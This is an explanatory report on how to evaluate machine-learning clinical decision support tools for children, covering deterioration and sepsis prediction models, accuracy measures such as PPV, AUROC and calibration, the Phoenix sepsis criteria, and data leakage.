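# Evaluating machine-learning clinical decision support in paediatric care

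## What these tools are and why children need separate tests

Clinical decision support (CDS) is software that gives a clinician patient-specific information or advice at the time of a decision. The oldest kinds are simple, such as warnings that two drugs interact or reminders that a vaccine is due. Newer kinds contain a prediction model, which is a formula or program, learned from data, that turns a patient's data into a probability or score. Children's hospitals use or are offered models that warn when a child on a ward is getting worse, estimate the risk of sepsis or read X-rays. Some recent tools answer clinicians' questions in text.

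In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded certain decision support functions from the legal definition of a medical device. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), explains how the regulator interprets this exclusion. A hospital may therefore be the first organisation other than the developer to test a tool that falls outside device law.

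### From patient record to action

A common example is a tool that warns staff when a patient on a ward may be deteriorating. *Technical Approaches to Predicting Acute Deterioration in Pediatric Inpatients* (Lau, Orgler and colleagues, 2026) describes three parts: staff record vital signs at regular intervals, an algorithm converts them into a risk score, and clinicians escalate care when the score is high. Even an accurate score doesn't help the patient if clinicians fail to respond properly. For a four-year-old with pneumonia, a nurse enters the child's heart rate, breathing rate and oxygen saturation in the electronic record. The software uses these, perhaps with recent blood results, to calculate a score. If the score passes the threshold, the level above which the tool raises an alert or makes a recommendation, a message appears on a screen. The nurse then goes to look at the child and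 decides whether to call a doctor or the intensive care outreach team.

The score can come from a hand-written rule. Hospitals developed paediatric early warning systems (PEWS) in the early 2000s for paper charts, so the arithmetic had to be easy. Some trigger an alert when any measurement crosses its limit. Others assign points to each measurement and add them up. Bedside PEWS, a well-known version, scores seven items, including heart rate and breathing effort, and runs from 0 to 26. A common threshold for action is a score above 4. Clinicians chose the items and the points, and a nurse can see at once why a child's score went up.

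In a learned model, a training procedure sets the points instead of a person. Developers supply past records with known outcomes, and the procedure adjusts the model until its scores match those outcomes as closely as possible. In *Early prediction of unplanned critical care transfers in children*, Tweedy, Mehta and colleagues (2026) describe a model of this kind, F-WIN, which they built at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. They trained it on 50,239 ward stays from 2019 to 2022, of which 609 ended in the outcome, essentially a transfer to intensive care followed within 12 hours by death, intubation, new non-invasive breathing support or drugs to support the circulation. The procedure builds decision trees, which are chains of yes-or-no questions about the data, and each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. F-WIN averages seven such models, for lead times from 1 to 24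 hours, and uses 647 variables. Some learned models are smaller. Logistic regression gives each variable a weight and adds up the results, so a trained model looks much like a PEWS chart.

A clinician can read a hand-written rule and object to it. When a model spreads 647 variables over many trees, the only practical check is to measure its results. A learned model can also learn the habits of the hospital that supplied its data. Ganatra, Shamim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Machine Learning on the Pediatric Intensive Care (PIC) Database* that a laboratory result appears in the record only when a clinical question prompted the test. The presence of a result therefore reflects what a doctor suspected, and a model may learn that local practice along with the child's physiology.

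It is still unsettled whether machine-learning models outperform hand-written scores on children's wards. Lau and colleagues found no systematic review that answers the question, but individual studies favour the learned models. Strutz, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning for Predicting Critical Events Among Hospitalized Children*, tested their model, pCREST, at a hospital whose data had not been used to train it. To catch 80% of the children who had a critical event, pCREST needed 6 alerts per true event and Bedside PEWS needed 11. Tweedy, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *P-WIN deployment*, found that a learned model in a Philadelphia intensive care unit caught 73% of deterioration events, while a rule-based tool caught 39%. The learned model also produced nearly twice as many alerts per patient-day. In both studies, the team that built the new model ran the comparison, and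 Strutz and colleagues used a reduced version of Bedside PEWS that included only vital signs.

### Counting hits and false alarms

Four measures appear in every evaluation, and three of them are calculated from a single table of counts. Tweedy and colleagues tested F-WIN on 22,180 ward stays from 2023 and 2024, of which 207 ended in the outcome. The counts below are approximate because they are calculated from the rates reported for a score taken eight hours ahead.

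| | Child deteriorated | Child did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 178 | 2,197 | 2,375 |
| Not flagged | 29 | 19,776 | 19,805 |
| Total | 207 | 21,973 | 22,180 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome whom the tool flags, here 178 of 207, or 86%. Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome whom it leaves unflagged, here 19,776 of 21,973, or 90%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who have the outcome, here 178 of 2,375, or about 7%. Staff would have to check about 13 flagged children to find one who was about to deteriorate. That ratio may be acceptable if the response to a flag is an extra check by a nurse, and unacceptable if it is a bed in intensive care.

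Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives. At a higher threshold, F-WIN's specificity rose to 95% and its PPV to 13%, but its sensitivity fell to 74% and the number of missed children rose from 29 to about 54.

The fourth measure, AUROC, needs no threshold. It is the probability that the model scores a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. F-WIN reached 0.93 at eight hours and Bedside PEWS 0.80. A model can have a high AUROC and a PPV of 7%, because PPV depends heavily on how common the outcome is. In a unit where 10% of children deteriorated, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a PPV of about 49%.

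The table also simplifies how a tool would be used on a ward. It contains one score per stay, taken eight hours before transfer to intensive care or, for children who were never transferred, at a random time. A live tool scores each child repeatedly, and each new score is another chance of a false alarm.

### Why adult results do not carry over

Heart rate is the clearest example. *Pediatric Vital Sign Distribution Derived From a Multi-Centered Emergency Department Database* (2018) reports that the median among children at emergency departments is 153 beats a minute in the first month of life and 140 at eleven months. A resting teenager's heart rate is nearer 75. A rate of 150 is normal in a newborn but alarming in a fifteen-year-old, so a cut-off that works for adults would flag nearly every healthy baby. NEWS2, the standard British score for adults, simply adds up points for each observation.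 *Prediction cardiovascular deterioration in a paediatric intensive care unit (PicEWS)* (2025) notes that the children's equivalents are more complex, partly because normal values change with age.

Doses also change with age, and not just in proportion to size. According to *Advancing Pediatric Dose Scaling* (2026), scaling an adult dose by body weight alone does not adequately reflect how a developing body handles drugs. *Global Prevalence and Associated Factors of Medication Errors in Hospitalized Pediatric Patients* (2026) cites reports that children are up to three times as likely as adults to experience a medication error, and lists complex dose calculations among the likely reasons. A prescribing tool that did well in adults was therefore tested on an easier version of the task.

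Anatomy and disease also differ between children and adults, and researchers have measured the resulting loss in performance directly. Laborie, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging*, gathered 20 studies that applied adult imaging models to children without adapting them. All but two reported worse performance. Sensitivity for lung nodules was 68–100% in adults and 26–68% in children, and the largest deficits were in children aged two and under. Erdman, Heller and colleagues (2025), in *Lack of children in public medical imaging data*, show one mechanism, which is that a young child's heart takes up more of the chest than an adult's. They trained models on adult X-rays to detect an enlarged heart, then ran them on healthy children under 11. The false positive rate rose steadily as age fell, and adjusting the contrast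 of the images did not fix the problem.

Some adult models can transfer to children if developers first correct for age. Ganatra and colleagues describe a sepsis model, trained on adults, that adjusted organ-function measurements for age. It classified 77% of children correctly without retraining. The study reported neither AUROC nor calibration (agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies), so the result justifies testing adult models on children but not relying on them.

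Serious outcomes are rarer in children, which lowers positive predictive value (PPV) and leaves fewer events for training and testing. Strutz and colleagues assembled 135,621 admissions from three US hospitals, with more than a decade of records from each. Critical events, defined as mechanical ventilation, drugs to support the circulation or death, occurred in 2.0% to 6.1% of admissions, depending on the hospital. Most teams have far less data. *The Pediatric Data Science and Analytics (PEDAL) Subgroup* (Heneghan, Walker and colleagues, 2024), a review of machine learning in paediatric critical care, found a median of 982 patients per article.

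Pooled public data do little to fill the gap. Ganatra and colleagues know of only one open database with detailed paediatric intensive care records, and it covers about 12,900 patients from one Chinese hospital. Erdman and colleagues counted 4,558 children among 489,743 patients (under 1%) in public imaging datasets.

Small samples cause the most trouble when an evaluator checks whether a tool works at every age. Even F-WIN's test set, large by paediatric standards, had only 207 events. Split evenly over five age bands, that is about 40 per band, and a sensitivity of 86% measured on 40 events is compatible with a true value from roughly 72% to 94%. With that much uncertainty, an evaluator could miss a real failure in infants.

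The last difference is in the records. A toddler cannot describe a headache, so the history comes from a parent, who may not have seen the whole illness. A school may have records of missed days and inhaler use, and another hospital may hold earlier blood tests. The tool therefore receives only part of the child's history, and the gaps affect both its inputs and the outcome label (the recorded event or diagnosis that the model learns to predict). For example, doctors define acute kidney injury by a rise in creatinine, a waste product in the blood, above the patient's usual level. Ganatra and colleagues note that most children reach intensive care with no earlier measurement on file, so researchers have to estimate the usual level before they can say who had the injury.

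### The stages of evaluation

An evaluation runs through six stages, each with its own question.

1. Defining the use: which children, which decision and which outcome is the tool for?
2. Accuracy on past records: do the scores separate children who had the outcome from those who did not, including, in external validation, patients from a hospital or population that played no part in building the model?
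3. Local validation: does that accuracy hold for the patients and data systems of the hospital that plans to use the tool?
4. Silent trial: does the model still perform on live patients, while its outputs stay hidden from those who treat them?
5. Effect on care: once clinicians see the output, do they act differently, and do children fare better?
6. Monitoring: does performance survive drift, the change over time in patients, data or practice that can make a model less accurate?

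### How far published tools get

Most tools stop at the second stage, and many do not complete it. Heneghan and colleagues reviewed 141 articles published between 2000 and July 2022, three-quarters of them from the last five years of that period. More than half the studies took place at a single site, and 72% were retrospective cohorts. Twenty articles (14%) reported external validation, and one model was in clinical use at the time of publication.

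The reviewers then wrote to the authors and learned what had happened to 64 of the 141 projects. Hospitals had never put 34 of the models into practice, and 17 were in active use. The other 13 had run only silently or had since stopped. The 17 in use are 27% of the 64 projects but 12% of all 141. The true share probably lies between the two, since authors with a working tool have more reason to answer.

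AUROC also appeared in 80% of the articles but PPV in only 40%, so readers often could not work out how many false alarms to expect. A model that always predicted survival would have an AUROC of 0.5 because it would give every patient the same score, so Heneghan and colleagues are mistaken when they warn that it would do well on this measure. It would do well on accuracy, the share of all patients classified correctly. In the F-WIN test, a tool that never flagged anyone would have been correct for 99% of the stays.

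Newer reviews give similar figures. *Applications of artificial intelligence in early childhood health management* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 133 studies from January 2021 to March 2025 and found external validation in 21% and routine clinical use for fewer than 5% of models. It covers everything from fetal ultrasound to genetic diagnosis, so the 21% does not show progress since the earlier review. Its figures are best treated as approximate, because the listed exclusions add up to 534 papers, not the 514 reported. *Machine learning for predicting clinical outcomes of hospitalised children* (Nkhono, van Lieshout and colleagues, 2026) found only 26 eligible studies in low- and middle-income countries. It rated 81% of the models at clinical readiness level 3 or 4, which is still short of use in care.

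Papers use the term "external validation" differently. Heneghan and colleagues use it for tests in another setting, such as a separate institution, while Tweedy and colleagues apply it to F-WIN's test on later patients at the same hospital. A same-hospital test cannot show whether the model depends on that hospital's way of working. Models tend to perform worse when tested elsewhere. For models that predict kidney injury after children's heart surgery, *Machine learning models for predicting postoperative acute kidney injury* (2026) found significantly lower performance in the externally validated studies. The loss was modest for pCREST, which had an unusually large training set. Its AUROC fell from 0.89 on later patients at its training hospitals to 0.86 at the outside hospital.

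## Defining the use, the patients and the outcome before testing

A tool's accuracy is measured on particular children, at a particular moment, against a particular definition of the outcome, and it can change if any of these changes, even when the software stays the same. Before testing, the evaluator should therefore write down who will act on the output and what they will do, which ages and wards the tool covers, when it makes a prediction and how far ahead, which event counts as the outcome, and which current practice it has to improve on. For example, many groups have built models to predict sepsis in children (organ damage caused by the body's own response to an infection), but few of these models predicted the same outcome.

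### The action, the children and the moment

The acceptable number of false alarms depends on the intended action. Alpern, Scott and colleagues (2025), in *Derivation and Validation of Predictive Models for Early Pediatric Sepsis*, trained models on 1.6 million visits to emergency departments in five US health systems and tested them on 719,298 later visits. The models use data from the first four hours to estimate whether a child will develop sepsis within 48 hours of arrival. The better model reached an AUROC of 0.94. According to PECARN, the research network behind the study, sepsis developed in 0.37% of the test visits. At a threshold that identified 90% of those children, specificity was 80.7%, and staff would see 59 alerts for each true case.

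Those rates imply an alert at about one visit in five. A department with 40,000 eligible visits a year would get about 21 alerts a day, and one every two or three days would be for a child who went on to develop sepsis. PECARN suggests using the model to decide who needs closer reassessment, not to trigger treatment automatically. Joseph and Kaplan (2025) add in *Predicting pediatric sepsis* that no targeted treatment yet exists to stop an infection from progressing to sepsis. An early prediction therefore helps only if it changes how staff monitor the child or how soon they respond.

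The age range matters because the youngest children are at higher risk. Gomes, Dhanoa and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting sepsis treatment decisions in the paediatric emergency department using machine learning*, studied 35,795 children under 16 at a London hospital. Babies up to a month old made up 4% of those triaged but 12% of those who needed antibiotics together with either large volumes of fluid or a ventilator. Alpern and colleagues included no child under two months, so a hospital cannot assume that their results hold for newborns. The ward also matters. Joseph and Kaplan note that staff on general wards may collect far fewer measurements than staff in intensive care, so a model built in intensive care may lack inputs on a general ward.

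Hospital staff must also be able to identify which children a live tool covers at the time it runs. Alpern and colleagues excluded visits with a trauma diagnosis, children who died in the department, children transferred to hospitals outside the database, and children who already had sepsis within the first four hours. Only the last of these exclusions can be applied at hour four, because coders usually enter diagnoses after the visit and nobody yet knows which children will be transferred or die. A hospital using the model would therefore run it on a somewhat different population from the paper's, and would need another way to find children who arrive already septic.

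The time of prediction can change the result more than the choice of algorithm. *Pediatric Severe Sepsis Prediction Using Machine Learning* describes a model for hospital inpatients whose AUROC was 0.92 at the onset of severe sepsis and 0.72 four hours earlier. Only the second figure measures prediction, because at onset the model is recognising sepsis that is already present. Researchers can count back from onset only because they have the complete record, so on the ward the software has to calculate a score at a moment that staff can identify in advance, such as triage or the start of every hour. The specification should state that moment, the period from which the tool takes its data, and the period in which the outcome must occur.

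Evaluators need to describe current practice just as exactly. Gomes and colleagues set their thresholds to give a sensitivity of 72.7% because earlier research had found that doctors recognised severe sepsis and septic shock with similar sensitivity. That is a reasonable starting point, but those doctors were assessing different patients, and the London models predicted treatments rather than diagnoses. A fair comparison requires scoring the tool and the clinicians on the same children, at the same moment, against the same outcome label.

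### How the definition of sepsis changed

From 2005, the standard definition of sepsis in children was a suspected or confirmed infection plus systemic inflammatory response syndrome (SIRS). SIRS required at least two of four signs: abnormal temperature, abnormal heart rate, fast breathing and abnormal white cell count. At least one had to be the temperature or the white cell count. A child with flu, a fever and a fast pulse could meet this definition, and many children who met it were only mildly ill.

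*International Consensus Criteria for Pediatric Sepsis and Septic Shock* (Schlapbach, Watson and colleagues, 2024) replaced the earlier definition of sepsis in children with the Phoenix criteria. A task force of 35 specialists surveyed clinicians, reviewed the literature and used data from more than three million hospital encounters at ten sites on four continents. Under the new criteria, a child has sepsis if clinicians suspect or have confirmed an infection and the child has at least two points for organ dysfunction.

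| Organ system | Points | What adds points |
|---|---|---|
| Lungs | 0–3 | Low blood oxygen despite breathing support; 2 or 3 points only on a ventilator |
| Circulation | 0–6 | Drugs to support the circulation, high lactate, low blood pressure for age |
| Clotting | 0–2 | Low platelets or abnormal results on other clotting tests |
| Nervous system | 0–2 | Reduced consciousness; 2 points for fixed pupils |

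Septic shock is sepsis with at least one point for circulation. The task force dropped the term "severe sepsis" because all sepsis is now severe by definition. The criteria do not apply to newborns still in hospital after birth or to premature babies who have not reached what the task force calls 37 weeks after conception.

The new sepsis label depends on which tests a doctor orders, because an unmeasured item scores zero. For example, a four-year-old with pneumonia whose oxygen saturation is 92% while breathing 40% oxygen gets one point. If a blood test shows a lactate of 6 mmol/L, the child gets a second point, for circulation, and meets the criteria for septic shock. If nobody measures lactate and the other items are normal, the same child does not meet the criteria for sepsis. In *External Validation of the Phoenix Sepsis Score in Children*, more than 85% of children lacked clotting data.

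Phoenix also serves a different purpose from an alert. Sanchez-Pinto, Bennett and colleagues (2024), in *Development and Validation of the Phoenix Criteria for Pediatric Sepsis*, chose the organ measures by how well they predicted death in hospital. The criteria had a higher PPV for death than the 2005 criteria, with similar or better sensitivity. Schlapbach and colleagues state that they did not design the criteria for screening or early identification. In their US data, 726 of the 1,049 children with suspected infection who died (69%) had met the criteria in the first 24 hours. Rodriguez and Deep (2024), in *Phoenix criteria for sepsis*, object that the main score leaves out the kidneys and liver. The task force defends this choice on the grounds that a version with eight organ systems performed about as well as the four-system version, which needs fewer tests.

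### What a new label does to the numbers

Sepsis is much rarer when it is defined by organ failure rather than inflammation. *External Validation of the Phoenix Sepsis Score in Children* covers 6,232 children whom emergency clinicians had provisionally diagnosed with sepsis or treated for it. Only 306 of them (4.9%) met the Phoenix criteria. A software alert that flagged the same 6,232 children would have had a positive predictive value of 100% against a label based on diagnosis or treatment, but 4.9% against Phoenix. Of the 60 children who died in hospital, 27 never met the Phoenix criteria.

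An early alert can also look worse under Phoenix when treatment succeeds. If a doctor responds to the alert with antibiotics and fluids and the child recovers before any organ fails, the alert counts as a false positive. *When Fever Hides Fire*, a systematic review of early recognition, argues that an alert before organ dysfunction may be a useful early warning. This objection is fair, but it could be used to excuse any false alarm, so the evaluator should decide in advance which of these alerts to count as useful.

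One alternative is to use treatment as the label. Gomes and colleagues did this because emergency staff start treatment for sepsis far more often than they see several organs fail. Only 45 children in their study went to intensive care and three died, too few to train a model on those events. But a model trained on treatment decisions learns to copy doctors, including those who overtreat. It can show whether a child is likely to receive antibiotics, but not whether the child needs them.

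Their four models show how little AUROC reveals about these choices. All four come from the same hospital and have the same target sensitivity.

| When the model runs | Outcome label | Frequency in test set | AUROC | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At triage | Antibiotics by injection or drip | 4% | 0.80 | 10% |
| After blood tests | Antibiotics by injection or drip | 38% | 0.78 | 57% |
| After blood tests | The same, plus large fluid volumes or a ventilator | 6% | 0.78 | 13% |
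| After blood tests | Admission for more than two days of antibiotics | 14% | 0.76 | 28% |

The AUROCs are almost equal, but the PPVs range from 10% to 57%. The two antibiotic models concern the same 1,138 treated children, but these children were 3.2% of everyone triaged and 24.2% of those who had blood tests. The PPV of 57% is probably higher than it would be in ordinary use, because the test set contained only children with complete records, who were more likely to receive antibiotics than the rest. If 24.2% of children received antibiotics, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a PPV of about 40%.

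### Why published sepsis models cannot be ranked

*A scoping review on pediatric sepsis prediction technologies in healthcare* (Tennant, Graham and colleagues, 2024) covers 27 studies of sepsis prediction in children beyond the newborn period. Twenty-three (85%) used data from a single centre, and AUROC ranged from 0.56 to 0.99. The lowest and highest values come from studies with quite different tasks, so the range does not simply run from bad models to good ones.

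The AUROC of 0.99 comes from a model that predicted severe sepsis at triage, in a dataset of 537,837 emergency visits of which 0.05% had the outcome. Most children in an emergency department are clearly not septic, and a model gets a high AUROC partly by ranking them below the sick ones. The AUROC of 0.56 comes from a model that predicted severe sepsis in intensive care, eight hours before an existing alert would have fired. All the children there were seriously ill, so it was harder to distinguish those who would develop severe sepsis from the rest. About 20 of the 493 had the outcome, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.39 to 0.76, so the model could be useless or fairly good.

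The other studies differ in similar ways. Some made their prediction at arrival, some within 24 hours of admission, and some only after a clinician already suspected sepsis. For the outcome, sixteen used a version of an international definition, eight used treatment or diagnostic codes, and a few used death. One used the results of another screening algorithm as its label for severe sepsis. Such a test can show that a model reaches the same answer sooner than the algorithm, but not that it is right more often. The outcome was present in 0.05% to 19.4% of cases in 20 studies, and in more than half of cases in five. Only one study tested its models separately in different age groups. Ten cited TRIPOD, a reporting guideline for prediction models, so many readers would have had to piece these details together.

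A shared definition removes only one of these differences. Chanci, Grunwell and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning model for daily prediction of pediatric sepsis using Phoenix criteria*, used the same criteria as Alpern and colleagues and reported an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.94 in Alpern's study. The higher figure does not make theirs the better model, because their patients were in two intensive care units of one health system, where about 8% developed sepsis. The model's strongest input was also an older organ failure score, pSOFA. Both pSOFA and Phoenix award points for poor oxygenation, low platelets, low blood pressure and reduced consciousness, so the model partly predicts one score from a similar one. Joseph and Kaplan report that it could identify sepsis about 19 hours before a child fully met the criteria, which would be valuable if it holds elsewhere. The model still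 needs to be compared with pSOFA alone, because a hospital would not need it if a nurse could get nearly the same warning by watching that score rise.

### Leakage

A model has leakage when it learns from information that would be unavailable or useless at the moment of decision. In clinical records, this information usually comes from tests that reflect a doctor's suspicion, such as an ordered blood culture. Suppose a doctor worries about a child at 10 a.m. and orders a culture. The order enters the record and raises the model's score, and at 4 p.m. the child's organs begin to fail. The model appears to have predicted sepsis six hours ahead, but its alert only reflected what the doctor already thought.

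The label can depend on the same clinical decisions that a model uses as inputs. To develop the Phoenix criteria for paediatric sepsis, the task force counted an infection as suspected when a child received antimicrobial drugs and had microbiological testing. A culture is one such test, so a model that uses culture orders to predict this label is using information that partly defines it.

The effect can be large. In the London data, all 1,138 children who received antibiotics were among the 4,700 who had blood tests for suspected infection. A rule that flagged every child with a blood test would have a sensitivity of 100%, a specificity of about 90% and an AUROC of about 0.95, compared with 0.80 for the real triage model. The rule would still be worthless, because it could flag a child only after a doctor already suspected an infection.

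Gomes and colleagues excluded blood culture results because emergency staff do not have them when they decide on treatment. However, their candidate inputs included whether the hospital admitted or discharged the child. That decision normally comes after triage, so using it would leak later information into any model meant to run at triage. Whether an input leaks depends on the intended use. A white cell count, for example, is a legitimate input only for a tool that runs after blood tests.

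Some leaks are harder to see, such as those in missing data. *Using machine learning to predict sepsis in kids*, Don't Forget the Bubbles' appraisal of the study by Alpern and colleagues, notes that a missing oxygen reading may mean that staff saw no breathing difficulty. The model would then be using a nurse's judgement, recorded only as a blank field. This is less serious than the culture example because the blank is available in real time, but the model could lose this information if the hospital began to measure oxygen in every child.

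An evaluator can check for leakage by listing when each input became visible in the record. A blood result, for example, becomes visible later than the time of the sample. The evaluator can then remove the inputs that reflect clinicians' decisions and test the model again. Alpern and colleagues did this with the nurse's triage category, and the model performed about as well without it. A sharp fall in accuracy would have suggested that the model was relying on the judgement it was supposed to support.

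### Checking the data behind a model: DATA-CARE

van Twist, van Winden and colleagues (2026), in *Data pipeline quality*, built a scoring tool for this kind of appraisal. DATA-CARE has five domains, each worth 15 points: study population, data, algorithm, outcome and report transparency. The domains contain 17 criteria between them, such as how the researchers recruited patients, handled missing data and labelled the outcome. A criterion earns half marks if the information is incomplete or the method is flawed. A total of 60 or more out of 75 means high quality, 45 to 59 moderate and below 45 low.

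The team used it to score 31 studies of algorithms that used continuous monitoring data from paediatric intensive care. Eight studies were rated high, 13 moderate and 10 low, with a mean score of 50.6 points. The median number of patients per study was 90. Scores were lowest for data and for report transparency, often because the papers did not describe the size and balance of the dataset or the missing values.

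The most worrying result is that nine of the 19 studies that used separate data to develop and test their algorithms had another form of leakage, in which information passes between the two sets. This happens when recordings from one child are in both sets, so that the model can do well by recognising the child. It also happens when researchers rescale the whole dataset before dividing it. Either mistake can make a model look better than it is.

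The evidence for DATA-CARE is weaker than its reported agreement of 93.5% suggests. That figure is for the three quality categories, and the two raters gave the same total score in only 63.6% of cases. Both raters belonged to the team that designed the tool. Two of the 31 studies were by the tool's lead author, and both were rated high. The published table gives one of them 17 points for data, although the maximum is 15 (the correct score would not change its category). The team also did not test whether high-scoring algorithms maintain their performance better in new hospitals. DATA-CARE is still a useful prompt for reading a paper closely, particularly if two people score it independently, as its developers advise. None of its 17 criteria is devoted to who will act on the output or when, so a good score cannot replace a written specification.

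### A specification for a sepsis alert

A hospital planning a sepsis alert for its emergency department could write the following, substituting its own numbers. The alert covers children aged 2 months to 15 years, except those whom the triage nurse records as injured. The software calculates a score one hour after triage and every hour after that until the child leaves the department. It uses age, known long-term conditions and the vital signs visible in the record at that minute, and it ignores test orders, test results and treatments. The score estimates the chance that the child will meet the Phoenix criteria for sepsis, or die with a suspected infection, in the next 24 hours. Children who already meet the criteria follow the existing sepsis protocol and do not count as predictions. Unmeasured Phoenix items score zero, and the evaluators will report how often this happens. They will also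 report, as a separate outcome, how many flagged children received intravenous antibiotics and more than 20 mL/kg of fluid without developing organ failure. When a score first passes the threshold, the child's nurse repeats the vital signs within 15 minutes and asks a senior doctor to examine the child within 30, but the alert does not start any treatment. The threshold must catch at least 85% of cases with no more than 15 flagged children a day, and if no threshold does both, the project stops. The evaluators will compare the alert with the nurses' current sepsis screen, applied to the same children at the same times, and report results separately for children under 1, aged 1 to 4, 5 to 11, and 12 or over.

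## Measuring accuracy on past patient records

Once the specification is written, the evaluator can run the model on the records of past patients whose outcomes the hospital knows. This retrospective test is inexpensive, puts no child at risk and can rule out a weak tool early. Suppose a children's hospital tests a deterioration model on 10,000 admissions, of which 100 (1%) ended in an event. The model scores each child once, and at its threshold it has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. The hospital can't decide from these two figures alone whether to switch the alert on, even though both are high.

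### Dividing the records

A model usually does better on the patients it learned from than on new ones. Ganatra and colleagues reviewed ten studies built on the Paediatric Intensive Care (PIC) database, an open dataset from one Chinese hospital. In one study, the developers tried more than 100 combinations of algorithms to predict which of 543 children with pneumonia would die in hospital. The best combination had an AUROC of 0.89 on its training patients and 0.70 on the others.

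To get an unbiased estimate of accuracy, developers divide the records into three sets. The model learns from the training set. The developers use a tuning set to make choices such as the threshold, and they don't use the test set until the end. If they see the test results and then change the model, they need new test patients.

To prevent leakage, all of a child's admissions should go into the same set. The sets should also be in chronological order. The example hospital could train on admissions from 2020 to 2023, tune on 2024 and test on 2025. A random split mixes old and new practice, so the test patients resemble the training patients more closely than next year's patients will. Alpern and colleagues gave their emergency sepsis models a harder test. According to The Brighter Side of News' *AI helps doctors detect sepsis in kids before it becomes deadly*, they trained the models on data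 from 2016 to early 2020 and tested them on data from 2021 and 2022, so the start of the pandemic fell between the two periods.

The test set should contain later records than the training set, and no patient should appear in both. These two rules can conflict, because a child with a long-term illness may have been in hospital in both 2022 and 2025. Removing such children from the test set excludes many of the sickest patients, but keeping them may inflate the measured accuracy, because the model was trained on their earlier records. The simplest solution is to report accuracy with and without these children.

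Sometimes researchers cannot split the data by patient or by date. Kapur, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Real-time prediction of cardiorespiratory deterioration during paediatric critical care transport*, studied critically ill children whom a specialist London team moved between hospitals. They had usable recordings from 1,519 of 6,471 transfers between 2016 and 2021, mainly because three teams shared two recording devices. They used 80% of the transfers for training, 10% for tuning and 10% for testing, and did not divide any transfer between sets. The records were anonymous, so they could not tell whether a child had travelled twice. They balanced the sets by outcome, not by date.

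None of the ten PIC studies split its data by time either. Outside users of that database would struggle to do so, because its curators shifted each patient's dates separately to protect privacy. Ganatra and colleagues describe this obstacle but still recommend a split by time.

### Setting the threshold

The threshold should be chosen on separate data, because one chosen on the test set will partly fit chance patterns in that set. Kapur and colleagues did this correctly in the transport study, which used one model for respiratory deterioration and one for cardiovascular. Every 15 minutes, each model estimates whether an event will occur in the next 15 minutes. To limit false alarms, the researchers chose thresholds that flagged at most 20% of the periods without an event in the tuning set, then applied them unchanged to 155 test transfers. The respiratory model flagged 20.8% of those periods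 in the test set, slightly over the limit. Setting the threshold on the test data could have met the limit exactly, but the result would have been a less reliable estimate of performance on new transfers.

A limit on the false positive rate is also hard for staff to picture. The published rates imply that the respiratory model flagged about 236 of the 1,031 test periods, 30 of them correctly. A transport team would therefore get an alert about every 65 minutes of monitoring, and seven out of eight alerts would be false. Ganatra and colleagues suggest starting from the workload, for example by reporting how many events a model detects when it raises about five alerts a day.

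### What AUROC hides

In the example hospital, the model flags 80 of the 100 children who deteriorate. It also flags 10% of the other 9,900, producing 990 false alerts. Only 80 of the 1,070 flagged children deteriorate, so the positive predictive value (PPV) is 7.5%. In a unit where 10% of children deteriorate, the same model would have a PPV of 47%.

| | 1% have an event | 10% have an event |
|---|---|---|
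| Events in 10,000 admissions | 100 | 1,000 |
| True alerts | 80 | 800 |
| False alerts | 990 | 900 |
| PPV | 7.5% | 47% |
| AUROC | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| AUPRC | about 0.3 | about 0.7 |

The last two rows assume that the scores form a bell curve of the same width in each group of children. AUROC is the area under a curve that plots sensitivity against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. Sensitivity is the share of children with an event whom the model flags, and the false positive rate is the share of children without an event whom it flags. Neither rate changes when a hospital has more children without an event, so AUROC stays at 0.93 while the proportion of alerts that are false rises sharply.

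AUPRC is the area under the curve of PPV against sensitivity. PPV is calculated from both true and false alerts, so AUPRC falls when events are rare. A model with no skill has an AUPRC about equal to the outcome's frequency, so readers need that frequency to interpret the number. The respiratory transport model had an AUROC of 0.851 and an AUPRC of 0.200. Events occurred in only 4% of the test periods, so the AUPRC, though low, is about five times the no-skill value.

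AUPRC is most useful for comparing models on the same patients. In one PIC study, a logistic regression model for death in hospital had an AUPRC of 0.176, compared with 0.140 for PRISM III, an established severity score. Neither figure can be fairly compared with an AUPRC from a unit with a different death rate. AUPRC also averages over thresholds that no hospital would use, so evaluators still need to report PPV and sensitivity at the chosen threshold.

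A model with a respectable AUROC can still be useless at its chosen threshold. Kapur and colleagues tested a simple cardiovascular model that used only background information, such as age and diagnosis. Its AUROC was 0.65, which is better than chance, but at its threshold it flagged 4% of the periods before an event and 11% of other periods, so a random alarm would have done better. A sepsis model in the PIC review had an AUROC of 0.87 but missed 54% of the cases. About 97% of the children it left unflagged did not have sepsis, which is only slightly higher than the 95.6% of all children in the study who did not have it.

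### Calibration

AUROC and AUPRC depend only on the order of the scores. Halving every predicted risk would make the predictions wrong but leave both measures unchanged. Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model gives 200 children a risk of about 20% and about 40 of them deteriorate, it is well calibrated at that level. If only 10 deteriorate, their real risk was 5%, and a doctor who took the prediction literally would overreact.

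A calibration plot compares predicted and observed risk across the whole range. The evaluator sorts the children by predicted risk, divides them into groups, and plots the share of each group who had an event against the group's average prediction. Points on the diagonal mean good agreement, and points below it mean that the model overestimates risk. Rare events make it harder to choose the groups. In the example, 80 of the 100 events are among the 1,070 flagged children, so ten equal groups would leave about 20 events spread over the lower nine, too few to judge any of them. Smaller groups at the top of the range would show more detail at the risk levels where staff act.

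Common training methods can damage calibration. Because events are rare, developers often give them extra weight or add artificial cases made by blending real ones. If 1% of children in a dataset have an event and developers give each event 99 times the weight of a non-event, a child with a true risk of 1% can get a prediction of 50%. The model may still rank children as well as before, but its scores are no longer risks. Kapur and colleagues weighted events in this way and did not report calibration. They show one period in which a real event followed a predicted probability of 0.91, but a doctor cannot learn from the study how often events follow such a prediction.

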